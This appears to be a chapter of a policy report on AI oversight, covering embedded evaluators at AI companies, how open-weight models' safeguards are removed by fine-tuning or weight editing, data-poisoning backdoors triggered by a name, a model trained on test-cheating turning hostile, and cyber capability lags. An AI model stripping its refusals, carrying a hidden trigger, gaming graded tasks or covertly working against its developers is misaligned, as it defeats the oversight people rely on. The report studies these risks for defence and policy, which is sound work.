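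METR had already spent part of the summer at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for exclusive access because a company whose models help build better models may widen its private lead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, took no payment and interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

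The evaluators also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, their host. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British parliament asked for the full version, but White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, while accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

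*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them, as it openly acknowledges. An accountant with similar ties would have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. He wrote before the November reports, which show that METR will contradict the company, but his point about authority still holds. METR can only publish, whereas a bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers. METR might reveal a growing private lead or a broken safety promise, but it could not stop executives from using a model, and a few people determined to hide a project from six visitors would have a fair chance of succeeding.

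OpenAI gives its evaluators less freedom, though Altman, its chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations taking part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week visit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

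Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

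Even limited access during development has advantages over testing the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier. But Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. If an executive had planted a loyalty in a model, the model would be doing what one of its developers intended. Evaluators who read the training data might find the loyalty, but only by chance.

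### Employees and trustees

Employees see more than any outsider, so they are the most likely to notice a colleague or an executive misusing a model. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. A company needs to stop its staff from leaking secrets, since a leak could give anyone access to a dangerous model. But evaluators will learn less if employees believe they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly with them.

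Employees can warn the public, and they can stop a project if enough of them refuse to work on it. The threat of a mass refusal weakens as AI does more of the research.

A company's board can overrule its management. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The trust offers some protection against one rogue executive, since the directors it elects could remove that person. If the company's leaders acted together, the trust would be almost the only internal obstacle, and the company's rules allow the trust's powers to be amended. The trustees would also have to find out what was happening in time to act, and they would depend on the company for much of what they know.

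## What happens when anyone can modify a released model?

Trustees, evaluators and employees can restrain a company only while it controls its model. Once a developer publishes the weights, each person who downloads them decides which safeguards to keep. Most developers test the version they release, but an attacker will use whichever version helps them most.

### Why the safeguards come off

Anyone who runs open weights can leave out the developer's filters. Hosting companies can add their own filters, but a customer who dislikes them can move to another host. After an open release, the main protection left is the refusal training inside the weights.

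Refusal training affects what a model will answer much more than what it knows. A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from an enormous collection of text. Developers later fine-tune it to refuse some requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes fine-tuning as usually adding a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. People with the weights can remove the refusals by training the model on examples in which it complies or by editing the weights that produce them.

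Other modifications add skills. Someone might train a model on specialist material, for instance, or teach it to use a web browser. This takes good data and more expertise than removing refusals does. People who can't remove refusals themselves can download a version that somebody else has already changed.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without intending to.

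### What modified models will do

Hossain and Kowal's team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tried nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models. They ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to find the most effective settings. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

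An attack counted only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, because careless tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but retains very little knowledge. Without this limit, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some models had little protection to lose, though. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering, and several of the 21 were base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant.

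The 21 models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In early tests of larger models, Hossain and colleagues got scores of 0.88 at 32 billion parameters and 0.93 at 70 billion, so size alone did not protect them. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that closed models may have similar weaknesses. She also calls open models essential to research and accountability.

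Losing the safeguards matters more when a model knows more. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how accurately it answered harmless questions on related science, then multiplied the two to get a rough score for dangerous ability. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

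Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and barely changed accuracy, which was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives a rough score for how much dangerous help a model provides. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both models, the smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards in place, so testing only the released versions would miss most of the difference between them.

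The score is only a proxy, because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. Removal by fine-tuning lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss.

A pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, compared intact and modified models on requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single message with no attempt at a jailbreak. About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. When the stated reason for a request changed from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

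The safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. Being open or closed therefore did not determine how well a model's original safeguards worked. But two modified models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed.

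### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model more skilled at causing harm, which none of these studies attempted. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give it a lot of extra training.

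The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. The model's refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another in hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

In biology, the modified model improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused requests and partly because it could browse the web. It scored about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3 on a set of outside tests, and about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

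Training gpt-oss in hacking achieved little. The original model had not refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and more hacking practice did not fix these problems. No model in the study, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, and other open-weight models already came close to matching it in biology. These findings helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. In the 2026 version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues call the net new harm from the release "limited".

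OpenAI was judging its own product, but it set itself a harder test than most developers do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such an attack before release. OpenAI's comparison with rival models may also have overstated how much the release added, because OpenAI did not give the rivals the same extra training, which might have brought them closer to the modified gpt-oss.

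But the result is a poor guide to later models. The hacking version failed because it lacked general competence at long tasks, and models have quickly improved at these since. Within weeks of the study, Anthropic caught the Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to do most of the work in real break-ins.

The baseline for marginal risk moves with each release, so Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High" if progress continues. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit on how dangerous a model it will release.

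### Copies of copies

Nobody can recall the copies of a released model, and there are soon very many of them. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

Modified versions spread in the same way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Others repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per model. Many of the copies can run on ordinary computers.

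People began publishing modified models much faster after November 2025, when a free tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. The average rose from about 89 new modified models a month before then to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Once one capable person has removed a model's safeguards, everybody else can use the result. The number of dangerous outsiders, which affects the chance of catastrophic misuse, therefore includes people who could not have modified a model themselves. Hardware still limits what they can run. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop but far weaker than the best models. Running the largest open models requires expensive machines or a willing hosting company.

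Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so Hugging Face could slow the spread by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere, though it does not say how many.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, though one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Hugging Face had labelled only 16.5% of these models as unsuitable for some audiences. The two counts used different search methods, so their totals do not show whether the number of such models is rising or falling.

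Most people who use these models are probably not planning mass harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and others processed documents or wrote erotic stories. An AI classifier labelled 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware, but nobody checked its labels by hand. Some of the demand is commercial. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that doesn't refuse requests, and other people then made 73 repackaged copies.

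Long chains of modification also delay repairs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models that have gone through two or more rounds of modification. If the original developer corrects a flaw, the correction reaches the final user only after each person along the chain repeats their work on the corrected weights and the user notices the new version. Many of these people are hobbyists with no duty to update their versions.

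### Poison that looks harmless

Anyone who supplies training data along the chain can also add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with no visible effect by itself can create a backdoor when someone mixes it with clean data.

In one experiment, researchers told a model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

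They think the clean data provides a contrast. If every training example contains both the name and the task, the data doesn't show which of them goes with German, and the model tends to associate German with the task of writing number lists. Adding many similar lists without the name or the German influence makes the name the better predictor of German.

The same thing happened with worse behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time. This rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the training examples were clean, while the rate under an ordinary instruction did not change.

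A person who checks each dataset separately could therefore approve both and still produce a model with a backdoor. These were laboratory experiments on small models, and Clarke and colleagues do not report any attacks that used the method. Closed developers can also train on poisoned data, but one company decides on the final mixture and can test the finished model. With an open-weight model, thousands of people choose their own mixtures, and those who use the resulting models may not know what data went into them.

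### Weights that improve with age

A published model can also become more capable after its release. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, has raised some models well above their advertised ability. In the gpt-oss experiment, a browser and extra training helped in biology, but nothing the researchers tried helped much in hacking.

The developer of a closed model can retest it and tighten access when a new training method appears, but the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for future methods before release. This is a reason to publish weights only for models that fall some margin below any danger threshold.

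### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

If refusals only hide dangerous knowledge, a more durable safeguard would be a model that never learned it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched the training documents for terms such as "pathogen" and set aside any document containing at least two such terms. The strictest version discarded them all, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

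The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. They did this for 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a batch of examples. The models still resisted learning the material, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier methods had withstood.

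That was the longest attack they ran, and it took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A state weapons programme might already have better data.

A simpler way around the filter is to give the model the information it lacks. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant scientific paper well when the prompt included its summary. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested withstood the prompt combined with fine-tuning. But the model may not add much for an attacker who has already found the right paper.

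OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology ability. The remaining data may still have been enough to learn from. Filtering therefore seems to work only if it removes nearly everything on a subject, which would also make the model less useful to legitimate researchers who study dangerous diseases.

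Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive skills without harming defensive ones, because the two are closely connected. Filtering has also done little to stop models from producing abusive text, which takes no specialist knowledge.

### Training a model to resist

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the model, for example by simulating attacks during training. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers tested such methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

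Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these defences to three models, and most left the models about as easy to corrupt as before. In a separate test, a model hardened by a method called TAR had a worst harm score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. But even before any attack, the hardened model answered only 18% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original, so few people would choose to use it.

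| Defence | What it withstood | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Best tamper-resistant training in outside tests (Casper and colleagues) | Several hundred steps | More fine-tuning |
| Booster, a defence tuned for Qwen3-8B (Hossain and colleagues) | A weak attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data | Full-strength fine-tuning |
| Filtering of biology text (O'Brien and colleagues) | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Fine-tuning plus the missing information in the prompt |

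These step counts are only a rough guide, because the number of examples per step varies and models learn faster from some data than from other data. The filtered models also had to resist learning new facts, while most of the others only had to keep refusing. Casper and colleagues list the lack of standard tests among 16 unsolved technical problems. They do not know whether developers can ever make models resistant enough to seriously hinder an attacker, since an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

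Hidden marks in the weights could help investigators trace a modified model back to its origin, but it is hard to make marks that are both inconspicuous and difficult to remove. Nobody has a practical way to test the thousands of modified models already online. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers and publish the rest, but this makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

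For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should assume that someone will remove its refusals and share the modified version. If that version would be too dangerous, the developer can still keep the model closed.

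## How long can a dangerous capability be kept from spreading?

Keeping a model closed stops its abilities from spreading only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. This delay, called the capability lag, gives people time to repair software and strengthen other defences before attackers have a model that nobody can monitor. In 2026, the lag for hacking was a matter of months, and most measures governments considered would lengthen it only slightly unless several countries adopted them.

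### Why abilities get cheaper

Training a program to identify the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls in cost to better chips and better algorithms. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the computing power needed for image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

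Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing power for training and f describes how efficiently that money turns into performance. They describe two effects of improving f. The access effect is that a developer can reach the same p with a smaller i, so more people can afford a given ability. The performance effect is that the same i produces a higher p, so the developers with the biggest budgets move further ahead.

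If chips and algorithms both keep improving at the rates above, the cost of training a model with a given ability halves about every 6.5 months. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train. The leading developer keeps spending $100 million on each model, while a smaller company can spend $10 million and a group of hobbyists $100,000.

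| Time since the ability appeared | Cost of training a model that has it | Who can afford it | What the leader's newest model would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $100 million | The leader | $100 million |
| 22 months | $10 million | The leader and the smaller company | $1 billion |
| 65 months | $100,000 | All three | $100 billion |

In general, if costs halve every T months and a follower has 1/R of the leader's budget, the lag is T × log₂(R) months. Doubling a follower's costs adds only T months to the lag, or 6.5 months in this example. The leader can also extend its advantage by increasing its budget. Pilz and colleagues report that large developers were doubling their spending on training every two years. At that rate, the leader's budget would grow from 10 to 19 times the smaller company's in 22 months.

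This is only a rough guide to language models, because the figure for algorithms comes from image recognition and because followers need data and skilled engineers as well as money. They also may not know the leader's methods. In 2019 OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies or another team makes the same discovery. A developer can therefore lengthen the lag without turning away customers by keeping its methods secret, though outside researchers then have less to examine.

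Publishing weights shortens the wait. If the smaller company releases its model's weights after 22 months, the hobbyists get the ability 43 months before they could have afforded to train such a model themselves. The public's wait therefore depends much more on how soon a developer willing to publish gets the ability than on what ordinary people can afford.

The leader's growing advantage may not protect anyone once a weaker model is dangerous enough. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements made little practical difference and followers could catch up. Similarly, an attacker whose model is skilled enough to shut down a power grid does not need a better one. The leader's better model can still help defenders if the leader uses it to find and repair weaknesses first. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous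 ability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period", and want developers to tell governments about such abilities early enough to use that time.

### How far behind were open models in mid-2026?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

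AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for people with one to three years of security experience, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

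The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. To take it over, a model must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The two bodies' results were similar:

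| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking overall | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
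| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

Older estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in general ability at six months to a year, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated that figure, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

These lags are much shorter than the 22 months in the hypothetical example. Followers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' budgets, costs may be falling faster than they did for image recognition, or distillation may be reducing the work followers have to do. The measurements are not enough to tell which of these explanations are correct.

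The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would not help if V4-Pro got stuck at the same step every time. V4-Pro also did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

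AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adjust its tests to get the best out of them. It also treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks, since it has fewer networks to test on. A model that stops halfway may lack a particular hacking skill, or it may be bad at keeping track of a long job. Better software around the model might fix the second problem without new training.

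Safeguards did little to make up for the lag. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

### A short lag can hide a large gap

A lag in months does not measure how much more a closed model can do. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running code of its own choosing. GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months before GLM-5.2's release,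 scored 57%. Both models scored about 99% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems.

School mathematics competition problems are now too easy to distinguish these models, but hacking tests are hard enough that the leading models can still score further ahead. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from just before those jumps, but AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements how quickly open models would make the same jumps.

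Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, became the next top open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Those models ran code of their choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

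Kimi K3 looked much stronger on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it took over the whole network in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, about three months earlier. The lag was therefore about three months if a single success counts as catching up, but Kimi K3 was still behind on reliability, since the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

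The right standard depends on the attacker. Someone who tries ten targets, with a 10% chance of success at each, has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one if the attempts are independent. A spy who must break into one particular ministry unnoticed needs a far more reliable model. Real networks also have staff and software watching for intruders, which "The Last Ones" lacks.

The gap in ability between closed and open models can grow while the time lag between them shrinks. Suppose the length of attack a leading closed model can complete doubles every 12 months, and open models are ten months behind. The closed model can then complete attacks about 1.8 times as long as open models can. If progress speeds up, so that the length doubles every four months, and the lag falls to six months, the ratio rises to about 2.8. These figures are invented, but hacking ability did advance very quickly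 in 2026.

By December, AISI had a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had taken five months to design and build. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in 15.4 hours and for $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, typically in 42.6 hours and for $429. The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools during the runs, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

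AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so customers could not simply have used them to do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the test was still difficult, and in 2026 OpenAI's own models went from never succeeding to succeeding on every attempt.

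If open models remain four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a lag that has already changed once. Catching up may take longer, since GLM-5.2 was far below Mythos Preview. But a later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, took less than five months to come close to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks.

### What could make the lag longer?

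Export controls on chips raise the cost of computing power for developers in the countries they target. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the controls seem to limit the resources available to Chinese companies, but DeepSeek still built highly competitive open-weight models because its engineers found more efficient methods. In the earlier example, a control that doubled the smaller company's costs would delay it by 6.5 months, and one that quadrupled them would delay it by 13 months. In either case, the delay would not grow over time.

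Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that chip controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay may be all that a nonproliferation policy needs, even if it disappoints a government that wants to win a race. An extra six months would be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to replace vulnerable software, but otherwise worth very little.

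Limiting distillation would also slow followers down. If distillation let the smaller company build its model for a quarter of the usual cost, the company would have the capability after nine months instead of 22. It is unclear how much distillation contributes to hacking skill in particular. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at building attacks. This is plausible, since a model trained on another model's answers may miss skills that rarely appear in the answers ordinary customers get. If so, distillation speeds up general progress more than progress in the most dangerous skills.

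Some American officials wanted to respond to distillation by restricting Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Narrower restrictions already exist. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, reports that a defence budget bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such rules may protect the Pentagon from a supplier it does not trust, but they do not lengthen the lag, because criminals and foreign users can still download the models.

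Controls on models themselves have a short and erratic history. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, justified the exemption by saying that the benefits of open-weight models "currently outweigh the risks". In May 2025, under President Trump, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a private letter to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's closed models, though Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the department was still not enforcing the earlier controls.

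Controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods, as Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. The June order also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering advanced abilities "without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir advised its customers worldwide to use open-weight models so they would not depend on a supplier. Restricting closed models can therefore increase demand for models that nobody can restrict.

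### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where people need something that only a few suppliers can provide. Banning the export of a file that thousands of people have already copied would achieve almost nothing, because any of them could supply it.

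A government could restrict sales of the expensive machines needed to run the largest open models, or require companies that rent them out to check their customers. These controls on computing power might stop a group from running thousands of attacks at once, or from giving a published model a great deal of extra training. But they could not prevent individual attacks as cheap as a run on AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2, which cost about $46.

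A government can do much more before a developer publishes a model than afterwards. While the developer still has the only copies, officials can require it to test a modified version and refuse a licence if that version is too dangerous. Refusing by mistake delays a useful model, but nobody can correct a mistaken approval once the model is published.

In the United States, such a licence would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that courts have treated computer code as expression and rarely let the government block publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, since they are numbers produced by an algorithm, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. A narrow rule covering only models with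 demonstrated dangerous abilities would probably be easier to defend than one covering every large model.

### One country's restraint

A licence binds only developers within a government's reach. Suppose that three developers would each publish a model with some dangerous ability as soon as they could build one, and that this would take a Chinese developer six months, an American one eight months and one in a third country 18 months. If only the United States forbids publication, the first such model still comes out after six months. If only China forbids it, the first comes out after eight months, a gain of two. If both forbid it, the first comes out after 18 months, a gain of 12.

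The example puts China first because Chinese developers lead in open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen among the most capable. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. A safer American model could help businesses that want a reliable base for their own products, but it would not constrain attackers, who could keep using whichever model was most dangerous.

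Governments have strong reasons to want open models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes governments from Brussels to Beijing promoting them and notes that Washington sees advanced ones as strategically valuable. Companies around the world build products on open models, and each government would prefer that they use its own country's models. If one government holds its developers back, it may lose the influence that comes with supplying those models, while attackers still get an equally dangerous model from another country.

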